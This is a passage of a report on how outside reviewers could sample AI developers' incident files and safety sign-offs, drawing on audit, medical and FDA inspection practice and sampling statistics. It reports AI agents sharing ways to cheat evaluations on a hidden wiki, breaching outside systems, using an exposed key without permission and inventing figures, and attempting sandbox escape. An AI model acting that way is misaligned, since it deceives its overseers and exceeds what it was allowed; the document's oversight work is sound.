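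The findings in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) are specific. One is that Deloitte had not identified and tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue in certain business units. The finding cites the paragraph of the auditing standard that the firm failed to follow, so anyone at Deloitte who disagreed would know exactly what to dispute.

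An audit can be deficient even if the company's accounts are right. In 2024, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of the 64 Ernst & Young audits they reviewed, and one company restated its accounts in connection with those inspections (PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026)). Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are right because they have only the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures. A reviewer of Larkfield's March incident file would face much the same limit. The file might show that the duty engineer had no adequate basis for calling the event a configuration fault, but not what the agent did on the other company's server.

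### What the deficiency rates can and cannot show

The PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | Audits reviewed in 2025 | With deficiencies | 2025 rate | 2024 rate | 2023 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
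| Deloitte | 64 | 3 | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| Ernst & Young | 64 | 3 | 5% | 28% | 37% |
| PwC | 64 | 6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| KPMG | 64 | 8 | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 9 | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| BDO | 29 | 10 | 34% | 60% | 86% |

The table's 13% deficiency rate for KPMG in 2025 covers only the audits that the PCAOB inspected. The PCAOB warns against applying it to all of the firm's audits, because its selection "does not constitute a representative sample" of them. Inspectors looked for audits that were likely to have problems, so the rate is probably higher than in the firm's work as a whole.

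Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose Larkfield closed 1,000 incident files last year, of which 100 looked risky. Staff mishandled 30 of the risky files and 18 of the other 900, so the true rate is 48 in 1,000, or just under 5%. A reviewer who picks 48 of the risky files and another 12 at random from the whole list would expect to find about 15 mishandled files out of 60, or 25%, which is about five times the true rate. The sample can also understate the rate if the reviewer is wrong about which files are risky, because the worst files may be among those that nobody opened.

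The PCAOB's own figures have the expected pattern. Each firm's report states how many of the deficient audits inspectors had chosen for risk. At PwC in 2025 it was five of the six, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), and at the other three large firms it was all of them. Adding up the four firms' figures gives this result:

| Inspection year | Deficient among audits chosen for risk | Deficient among all other audits reviewed |
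|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The split is approximate because the reports don't make clear whether the target team's choices count as risk-based. The right-hand column better represents ordinary audits, but it includes few audits from any single firm. A firm whose true rate of serious deficiencies is above 20% could still have none in twelve random audits. The board has known about the problem for years. Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, described a project to add random selection. CFO magazine reported that the project was meant to give a broader and more accurate picture of audit quality, especially at the Big Four.

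Deficiency rates also depend on which firms the inspectors visit. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found Part I.A deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*). In its separate programme for audits of brokerage firms, it found fault with 66% in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). That programme covered 103 audits by 61 firms (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2026).

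Comparisons over time are also difficult because the inspectors may change as well as the auditors. The combined rate for the Big Four was 12% in 2020, rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical. It estimates that chance alone would produce the fall from 2024 to 2025 about once in 14,000 times, a calculation the AI model Claude made and the author checked. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%.

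The author suspects the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC (2026)). The four reports' dates also span nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. This might mean some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed. The author admits this is speculation about a confidential process.

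If the PCAOB had only started picking easier audits for its risk-based sample, the rate among the other audits should have stayed about the same, but it fell from 20% to 2%. A change in the risk-based selection is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Better auditing and softer grading would each lower the rate in both groups, and nobody outside the PCAOB can tell which happened without seeing the draft findings. Reviewers of AI developers could avoid some of this problem by keeping a few old files and having new staff grade them again each year. If the grades rise on these unchanged files, the reviewers have become more lenient.

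The PCAOB is moving away from reviewing individual files. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved amendments to the rule on audit firms' quality control on 2 November 2026, and that the PCAOB's chair plans to build inspections around firms' quality control systems. A PCAOB presentation describes a shift from an "engagement-centered" to an "integrated" model, in which inspectors would still review some audits. This could reveal causes of problems that a single file does not, but it would give outsiders fewer individual decisions from which to judge whether a firm's system works in practice.

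### Doctors in Ontario

The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which licenses the province's doctors, has used file review mainly to help practitioners improve. Historically, it has selected some doctors for peer assessment at random and others because of their age. The College sends each selected doctor an assessor, who is a doctor in the same field. The assessor reads a sample of the selected doctor's patient records, discusses them with the doctor, and writes a report.

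If the care looks satisfactory, the review ends. Otherwise, the College's quality assurance committee can require further training and assess the doctor again. Under Ontario's Health Professions Procedural Code, it can also have the doctor's practice temporarily limited, after giving the doctor a chance to respond in writing.

The Code keeps most of what the assessor learns confidential and out of disciplinary hearings, although the committee can still pass a doctor's name to the College's investigators if it believes the doctor may be incompetent or guilty of misconduct. This confidentiality gives a doctor less reason to be defensive in the interview than an auditor whose result may appear in a public report, but it also means patients learn very little. The interview probably matters more in these assessments than in an audit inspection. A doctor may have reasoned soundly but written only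 a brief patient note, and the assessor can ask what the doctor considered and rejected. An engineer triaging an incident at three in the morning may also write a brief note despite sound reasoning, and a reviewer could ask the engineer the same question.

### Complaint files at medical device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something closer to incident review. A company that makes insulin pumps, for example, must decide for each complaint whether to investigate and whether the law requires a report to the FDA. An FDA investigator who visits the factory can read complaints that the company decided not to report and judge whether those decisions were right. If the company decides not to investigate a complaint, it must record why. Larkfield's triage note, "configuration fault, no further action", would be a poor record by this standard because it gives a conclusion without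 reasons.

At the end of a visit, the FDA investigator normally lists any objectionable conditions in writing, and the company can respond with its corrections. If the response is inadequate, the FDA can send a public warning letter or take the company to court.

For more than two decades, FDA investigators used a guide called the Quality System Inspection Technique, which included statistical sampling tables. According to the tables, an investigator who read 35 records and found none faulty could be at least 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all the records were faulty. On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced the technique with an updated compliance programme, 7382.850 (FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Compliance Programs* (2026)). The new method applies to all quality system inspections of device makers, whether routine, before approval or in response to a suspected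 problem (Mullen and Baumhardt's *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (2026)).

The FDA's old guide to medical device inspections gave investigators flow charts and sampling tables, while its new programme organises inspections around risk (NSF's *FDA Medical Device Inspections*). Investigators choose what to examine using "critical thinking", earlier recalls and incident reports, and the manufacturer's own risk files, according to *FDA's New Medical Device QSMR* by Nimonik, a compliance software company. They can also now see internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they did not routinely see before, according to PQE Group's *From QSIT to CP 7382.850*.

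This gives investigators more freedom to follow a lead and more material in which to find one. But a sample chosen by judgement cannot support a statement such as "fewer than 10% of the records are faulty". Investigators who rely on the company's risk files to decide where to look may also miss problems, since a company will not have a file on a risk it has overlooked. An AI reviewer who chose incidents by Larkfield's severity scores would have missed the March event.

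### Whether review changes what people do

Falling deficiency rates are weak evidence that inspection works, because the inspectors decide what counts as a deficiency. Researchers have therefore looked for effects on things that inspectors do not grade.

Some countries refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even those with clients listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in these countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspection. The auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also contained fewer signs that managers had manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began, which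 makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were already better. But countries that refuse access may differ in other ways that changed over the same period.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied investors instead, using the fact that inspections began at different times for different auditors and companies. Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings news once a company's auditor became subject to inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The study measures only what investors believed, and they might have been wrong.

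Audit clients seem to have reacted much less to the inspection reports. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman compared PCAOB inspections with the older system in which accounting firms reviewed each other. They found that firms with worse reviews tended to lose clients under the older system, but they found no such response to the PCAOB's reports. They concluded that outsiders had learned less about the quality of audit firms since the inspections began. A public report may not put commercial pressure on a firm if customers cannot use it to tell which firm is better.

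Randomised evidence is stronger, though it comes from other fields. California's workplace safety regulator picked some businesses in hazardous industries for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared them with similar businesses that were eligible but not picked, in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses, and their cost fell by 26%. These inspectors could see a missing guard on a machine and order the owner to install one, which is more direct than reading a file about a past decision.

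The closest medical equivalent to a practice review without penalties is "audit and feedback", in which someone measures a clinician's work against a standard and tells them the result. Noah Ivers and colleagues pooled 140 randomised trials for a Cochrane review in 2012. In the typical trial, the share of clinicians' decisions that followed the recommended practice rose by 4.3 percentage points. The effect tended to be larger where performance was initially poor, and where the feedback was repeated and included clear targets and a plan for reaching them. A reviewer who gives Larkfield a list of faults and never returns should probably expect a smaller improvement.

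In one South African trial, hospitals complied much better with an accreditation programme's standards without clearly improving in quality. Researchers randomly assigned 20 public hospitals in the province of KwaZulu-Natal either to enter the programme or not. Salmon and colleagues reported in 2003 that average compliance rose from 38% to 76% in the hospitals that entered and barely changed in the others. They found little or no effect on most of the separate quality indicators they had chosen, such as patient satisfaction, although with only 20 hospitals the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

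Inspection can evidently change conduct, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and some of the improvement may be limited to what the inspector measures. None of these studies concerns AI developers.

### The KPMG leak

An inspection can lose much of its value if the firm learns early which files the inspectors will open. This happened at KPMG between 2015 and 2017. The firm had done badly in recent inspections and wanted better results. It hired a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential inspection information with him. Others then passed on lists of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. One of these sources still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG.

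In 2016, senior KPMG staff used the list to arrange secret re-reviews of bank audits on it. The auditors had already signed their opinions, but the standards of the time gave them 45 days to finish assembling each file, so staff could look for gaps and improve the record before the inspectors saw it. The PCAOB would then have graded files that KPMG had specially prepared, and any conclusion about the firm's other audits would have been too favourable.

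A KPMG partner who had received advance word of an inspection reported the scheme in early 2017. The firm dismissed several people, including the head of its US audit practice. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In June 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty to the SEC, which had also found that some of the firm's auditors had cheated on internal training exams.

The PCAOB's rules already gave KPMG no say in which files were selected, but this was not enough because people moved between the regulator and the firm, and the files could still be changed. For AI, the second weakness is easier to fix. An outside body could hold a locked, time-stamped copy of each incident file from the day it closes, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. A developer that learned of the selection early could then still prepare its staff for the interviews,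 but it could not improve the record undetected.

Staff moves are harder to deal with, because few people are qualified to do the reviews and most of their possible employers are developers or organisations that work with developers. A reviewing organisation could restrict the list to staff who need it, draw the random part of the sample as late as possible, and make staff wait before joining a company they have reviewed. A long wait would discourage some good candidates from becoming reviewers.

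### What carries over to AI developers

Much of this procedure could apply to AI developers with little change. The reviewer would choose the files, the developer would see each finding in draft and could respond, and someone would return later to check the correction. The reviewer should report results from random and risk-selected files separately, as the PCAOB effectively does. PCAOB inspectors may also compare their own view of an audit with the firm's internal inspection findings. Larkfield's reviewer could likewise compare its view of the July release with the dissent report. If the reviewer finds a serious flaw that the dissenter missed, the internal check may be weak, but if the dissenter found it and the leaders ignored it, the leaders are at fault.

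The PCAOB's funding model is also worth copying. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so the accounting firms it inspects don't hire the inspectors or set their pay. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each developer hires its own auditor.

There are so few developers and major releases that a reviewer can read the main file behind every sign-off and needs to sample only the incidents. But comparisons between companies would be unreliable. The PCAOB compares audit firms that do the same kind of work under the same standards, but one AI developer may have more mishandled files than another because its monitors catch more events, or because it opens files for events that its competitor ignores.

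Independent peers are also hard to find for AI developers. The Ontario College can choose among many doctors in the same specialty who have no connection to the doctor being assessed. Someone who has run a frontier training programme probably works for Larkfield or one of its rivals, or used to. A reviewer may have to pair a technical expert who has disclosed their interests with an experienced inspector from another industry who has no such interests.

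Auditors and doctors also belong to licensed professions. The PCAOB can bar a person from auditing public companies, and the College can restrict a doctor's practice. Nobody licenses Larkfield's duty engineer or its head of safety, and no professional body has taught them what a competent triage note contains. A finding would therefore normally be against the company, and its consequences would depend on the law or contract the reviewer was working under.

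The lack of settled standards may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a licence. The finding against Deloitte could cite a paragraph of a standard that bound the firm. For much of what Larkfield does, reviewers would have only voluntary guidance and professional opinion to go on, and two competent reviewers might disagree about the same file. The best starting point is probably Larkfield's own published framework, which California law requires a large developer to follow. A finding that Larkfield skipped a step it had promised is much harder to dispute than a finding that its risk estimate was too low. For questions of judgement, two reviewers could grade some of the same files independently. If they often disagree, their findings should carry less weight until they agree on what to look for.

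Review findings can go out of date faster for an AI developer than for a company's accounts. The PCAOB's 2025 inspections generally covered accounts for years ending in 2024, and the results appeared in August 2026. A company's accounting changes slowly enough for such a report to be useful, but Larkfield might have replaced the model, the sandbox and half of the safety team in that time. To affect the next release, a reviewer would have to read incident files within weeks of their closing and send Larkfield the urgent findings at once, leaving the public report for later. On re-review, the original sandbox may no longer be in use, but the reviewer could check whether the engineer on duty during a new incident wrote down the reasons for the score.

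## Listing the incidents and decisions, then drawing the sample

A random sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from. If Larkfield's duty engineer had dismissed the March event at triage, a regulator could pick 200 of the company's incident files at random, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still not know the event had happened. The reviewer's first job is therefore to work out what the complete list (the population) should contain and how much of it is missing.

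### Incidents that outsiders found first

The clearest example from 2026 is DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. From late May, agents working on OpenAI's evaluation tasks used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on the tasks. The activity lasted roughly two months, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit, found it in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

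OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely and had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

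OpenAI later explained that it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. If OpenAI applied that definition consistently, its list of security incidents would have omitted the wiki activity and still been complete by its own standard. A legal definition might not have covered the episode either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that it fits none of the categories in the EU's Code of Practice cleanly. OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about it, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. A reviewer who wants to check classification decisions therefore needs to sample from a wider population of events than either the legal definition or the developer's own covers.

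Third parties were also the first to report other incidents. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in it on 21 July, a day after making the connection. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

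### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI set out a voluntary scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, so it covers events that involve no security breach, like the wiki episode. Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish it.

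Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face incident would have gone into that last group, so the cases outsiders most want to hear about may have no deadline.

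OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, a model answering a question about a county's earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures and made them up. OpenAI warned that the six reports didn't cover every case it knew about or show how often such cases happen, so a reviewer can't treat them as the whole population of incidents or as a random sample from it.

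The dates in the reports are more useful. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discoveries on 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so OpenAI published 114, 69 and 38 days later. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In one case, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. OpenAI seems not to have discovered this until 25 May. If so, a list of 2025 incidents drawn up that December would have missed it even if everyone had been honest.

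The most valuable record the framework creates for a reviewer is the list of everything employees flagged, including the cases that senior staff decided not to pursue. OpenAI has not promised to publish this list, so the reviewer should ask for it and draw some files from the rejected cases.

### Tens of thousands of candidate events

A developer that sets a low bar for flagging events has the opposite problem. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, first reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are examining tens of thousands of events. The total combines successful and failed attempts to get past safeguards, in real use and in internal tests, some of which were designed to make models misbehave. Most of the events are not known to have caused any harm. The sources expect the total to grow.

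A small rate can produce a large total. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could complete only by escaping. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. The "tens of thousands" are therefore candidates, and someone still has to remove duplicates and staged tests and decide which of the rest are incidents. A reviewer needs to check that sorting, because a developer can shorten its list considerably by being strict about what counts as an incident.

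### Building the population from several records

No single record contains every event. Larkfield's reviewer would start with at least five.

| Record | What it tends to contain | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring logs | Actions that match a rule or look suspicious to a monitoring model | Behaviour that nobody designed the monitor to notice; unmonitored runs |
| Support tickets | Harm or odd behaviour that customers saw | Events in training, before the model has customers |
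| Paused runs and outages | Events that interrupted work | Agents that disrupted nothing |
| Outside complaints and research | Activity on other people's systems | Events that stayed inside the company |
| Staff reports | Events that looked wrong to someone who knew the system | Events that staff did not see or did not want to report |

In aviation, extra records add both reports and detail. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% already received from other sources.

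AI developers have some records that airlines lack. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that conversations in which a user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. A reviewer could use signals like worsening mood to choose which customer conversations to search, including those nobody filed a ticket about.

Reviewers need to check records of paused runs against what the computers did. In the alert system that OpenAI offers to software developers, a "paused" flag means only that the system registered a block, and the agent may have kept running. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A log of pause commands would make that event look shorter and safer than it was.

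To reconcile the records, the reviewer first has to decide what counts as one event. SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts for the German wiki, and Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits, but a reviewer would probably count one incident or a handful. Larkfield's reviewer might treat actions as a single event if they came from the same training run and exploited the same gap. The reviewer should write the rule down before counting, because a developer could otherwise merge ten awkward events into one, or split a trivial one into several, to make the sample look cleaner.

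The reviewer then matches entries across the records by request number, time, model version and the system the agent reached. Somebody has to explain why any entry appears in only one record. If a hosting company complained about a Larkfield agent on 14 March and the monitoring log for that night is empty, either the monitor failed, the log is incomplete or the agent belonged to someone else.

The Hugging Face case shows what can happen when nobody does this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one internal team noticed agents using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the service that hosted the board, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They fixed the faults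 they could see and restarted the evaluations, and agents broke into Hugging Face within a week. OpenAI had a record of the outage, and some of its staff had seen the warning signs, but the company had not connected the two.

Matching also identifies flagged events that have no incident file, and the reviewer should sample these too. Suppose Larkfield's monitors flagged 20,000 events last year and staff opened incident files on 1,000. The reviewer draws 100 at random from the other 19,000 and finds that two should have had files. That suggests about 380 missing files, although with only two found, the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 1,300. This sample is the part of the review most likely to find an event like the one in March.

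The reviewer also needs a complete list of decisions. Larkfield's register might show 12 major sign-offs in a year, covering releases, internal launches and the start or restart of large training runs. The reviewer can compare the register with records the company keeps for other reasons. Computing bills show which large runs took place, and service logs show which model versions answered customers. If customers used a version that has no sign-off, the reviewer has a finding before reading any safety cases.

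### Estimating how many incidents are on no list

Reviewers can use capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting animals, to estimate how many events appear in none of the records. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch gives an estimate of the fraction of the lake's fish that were in the first catch.

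Suppose Larkfield's internal log for the year contains 80 events in which an agent reached a system outside the company. Complaints, researchers' reports and news stories contain 30 such events, and 20 events appear in both. The log thus holds 20 of the 30 events that outsiders found, or two-thirds. If it also holds two-thirds of all such events, the total is:

80 × 30 ÷ 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 90 different events, so about 30 appear in neither. With only 20 matches the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% interval for the total number of events runs from about 94 to 143. The method gives the reviewer a reason to ask Larkfield for more records, though it does not identify the missing events.

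The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an event no more or less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true. An agent that crashes another company's website is likely to both set off Larkfield's monitor and prompt a complaint, while one that only reads a few pages may do neither. Because the same events tend to appear on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

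The bias can be severe. Suppose there were really 200 events, 100 conspicuous and 100 quiet. The log contains 70 of the conspicuous events and 10 of the quiet ones, while outsiders find 28 conspicuous events and two quiet ones. The lists again contain 80 and 30 events, with an expected overlap of about 20, so the formula again gives about 120. The estimate would be about 80 events too low, and the reviewer could not tell from the totals. Separate estimates for conspicuous and quiet events would help if the lists contained enough quiet ones.

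A second kind of dependence arises when people copy entries from one list to the other. If an outsider complains and Larkfield then adds the event to its log, Larkfield did not find the event independently. Suppose eight of the 20 shared events entered the log this way. Removing them from the log leaves 72 events there and 12 in both lists, and the estimate rises to 72 × 30 ÷ 12 = 180. The reviewer therefore needs to know when Larkfield created each log entry as well as when the event happened.

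Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If the reviewer fails to recognise five of the 20 shared events because the outsiders recorded them in a different time zone, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 160.

The method could easily reassure people too much. For example, AI News reports that OpenAI's internal monitor flagged every interaction that staff had independently reported, along with others they had not. Under the formula, this complete overlap implies that the monitor missed nothing. But staff and the monitor may both catch the same obvious misbehaviour and miss something subtler. A third list can help to test for this kind of dependence, but no number of lists can account for events that none of them could have recorded.

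### How many files to read

With the population settled, the reviewer can decide how many files to draw. Suppose a share p of the files is bad, meaning that the developer seriously mishandled the event. Each file drawn at random from a long list has a chance of 1 − p of being sound. The chance that all n files in a sample are sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one bad file is:

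1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of files are bad, a random sample of 10 includes at least one bad file about 40% of the time, and a sample of 59 does just over 95% of the time. Once the list is long, its length hardly matters. A sample of 59 is almost as likely to include a bad file when drawn from a list of 200,000 as from a list of 2,000.

For a short list, the formula understates the chance of finding a bad file, because each sound file the reviewer draws leaves a higher share of bad files among the rest. If 10 of 200 files are bad, the chance that the first file is sound is 190/200, the chance that the second is also sound is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the exact chance that every file drawn is sound. This adjustment is one form of the finite-population correction. The table shows how many files a reviewer must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad file when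 5% are bad.

| Files on the list | Bad files | Files to read |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 31 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 200 | 10 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| Very long list | 5% | 59 |

The correction cuts the sample by a large share only when the list is short, and in that case the reviewer still reads much of the list.

If the reviewer reads 59 files and finds nothing wrong, Larkfield may still have bad files. If 5% or more were bad, a sample of this size would come up clean less than one time in 20. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, but a list of 1,000 could still contain more than 40 bad files. In general, n clean files put the upper limit at about 3/n. A hundred clean files support a claim of less than 3%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300.

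These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad file. If a tired or inexperienced reviewer misses three in ten, a true rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and the chance of finding at least one bad file in a sample of 59 falls from 95% to about 88%. The reviewer would need 85 files to get back to 95%. Using two careful readers may help more than drawing a larger sample.

### Reading more of the severe files

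A simple random sample of Larkfield's 1,000 incident files would contain few severe ones, because most files concern minor events. Reviewers usually solve this by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and sampling each at a different rate. For example, the reviewer could read all 40 severe files, 40 of the 160 medium ones and 60 of the 800 minor ones.

| Severity | Files on the list | Files read | Bad files found | Rate | Estimated bad files |
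|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4 |
| Medium | 160 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 16 |
| Minor | 800 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 11 | | 60 |

The estimate is 60 bad files in 1,000, or 6%. Dividing the 11 bad files by the 140 that the reviewer read would give 7.9%, which is too high because severe and medium files are far overrepresented in the sample. The reviewer has to multiply each group's rate by the size of the group, then add the results.

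The 6% is uncertain. The severe group adds no sampling error, since the reviewer read all of it. For a group that the reviewer has partly read, the finite-population correction multiplies the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the group and n the number of files read. This reduces the standard error by about 13% in the medium group. For the whole list, the standard error is about 23 files, which puts the true total very roughly between 15 and 105. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the minor group, so reading more minor files would make the overall rate more precise. A reviewer who mainly wants to prevent disasters might reasonably leave the estimate rough and spend the time on the severe files instead.

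Larkfield's own staff assigned the severity scores, and some will be wrong. These errors matter less here than in a review that opens only high-scoring files, because a severe event with a minor score still has a 60 in 800 chance of selection. The estimate remains unbiased because the reviewer draws at random within each group, though wrong scores make it less precise. The reviewer should also record, as a separate finding, how many minor files deserved a higher score.

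The 6% also excludes events that never reached the list. The capture-recapture estimate implied 120 events in which agents reached outside systems, and the log held 80 of them. If the reviewer counts the other 40 as mishandled, the rate rises from 6% to 9.6%, or 100 bad outcomes among 1,040 events. These two rates rest on very different assumptions, so a report should give them separately.

### Sign-offs are too few to sample

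Sampling works badly for Larkfield's 12 major sign-offs. If one was unsound, a reviewer who checks three has a 25% chance of picking it, and even a reviewer who checks 11 has only a 92% chance. If two were unsound, a sample of three would miss both more than half the time. An unsound sign-off may also matter far more than a bad incident file, because a release can give millions of people access to the model.

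The reviewer should therefore examine every major decision and sample the claims within each one. A safety case might contain 80 supporting claims. Suppose ten are critical, meaning that the top-level claim fails if any one of them is false. The reviewer tests all ten, then draws 20 of the other 70 at random. If four of those 70 are unsound, the random draw has about a 75% chance of including at least one. Drawing at random matters because the safety team has probably worked hardest on the claims it expects reviewers to test.

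The reviewer should judge which claims are critical before asking Larkfield's team for its judgement. There may be hundreds of minor decisions, such as approving a small change to a system that staff already use. The reviewer can sample these in the same way as incident files, after checking that nobody has labelled a major decision as minor.

### When to widen the sample

A reviewer who finds a bad file will want to read more, and should decide how many more before the review starts. Otherwise the developer will argue that one error in 59 files is bad luck, the reviewer will suspect a pattern, and they will have no agreed way to resolve the dispute.

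To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of files on a long list are bad, a reviewer needs a sample of 59 files with no bad ones, 93 with one, or 124 with two. Reading 59 and going on to 93 only if a bad file turns up gives the developer a second chance to pass. If the true rate were 5%, the developer would then pass about 7.5% of the time, not the intended 5%. Starting with 70 files and extending to 100 after one bad file keeps the chance of passing at a 5% rate just under 5%. If a second bad file turns up, the reviewer should stop trying to show that the rate is low and estimate it instead.

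The reviewer also needs to search specifically for how far a particular fault has spread. If a triage note dismissed an alert without reasons, the reviewer might pull every note that the same engineer wrote that month and every alert from the same monitor. These extra files should not count toward the overall rate, because the reviewer chose them expecting to find faults.

Further sampling is pointless if the reviewer finds that somebody altered a file after closing it, or gave an event a low score to avoid a report, because the reviewer can no longer assume that the remaining files were kept honestly. The reviewer should then read everything the people involved handled and rebuild the population from records they could not edit.

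The reviewer should count a missing file as bad until Larkfield produces it, and should never accept a substitute. Otherwise, a developer could improve its results by losing its worst files.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

As the KPMG leak showed, a developer that learns the selection early can prepare for it. A developer can also adapt to a selection rule that never changes. If the reviewer always reads only events scored four or higher, Larkfield's engineers will have a reason to score events as threes. Every event therefore needs some chance of selection, including minor events, rejected alerts and files a reviewer read last year.

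In the example above, each minor file had only a 7.5% chance of selection. But if an engineer wrongly marked ten severe events as minor, the reviewer would have about a 54% chance of opening at least one of those files.

Larkfield should first freeze and number the list and deposit a digital fingerprint of it with an outside body, so that nobody can later add or remove entries without detection. The reviewer should draw the sample only after that. Neither side should be able to steer the draw, so the starting number for the random selection could combine a public lottery result, from a date fixed in advance, with a secret number that the reviewer has already deposited under seal. If the reviewer used the lottery result alone, Larkfield could work out the selection as soon as the result was published. After the review, the reviewer reveals the secret number, and Larkfield can repeat the calculation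 to confirm that the draw was fair.

The reviewer can also ask for more files than they intend to read, and vary the month in which they ask. If Larkfield hands over 200 files without knowing which 140 the reviewer will open, its staff have little reason to rehearse answers about any particular one. Finding the extra files takes the developer some time, so the reviewer should not ask for so many that staff stop their safety work to find them.

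## Reviewing how an incident was handled and reported

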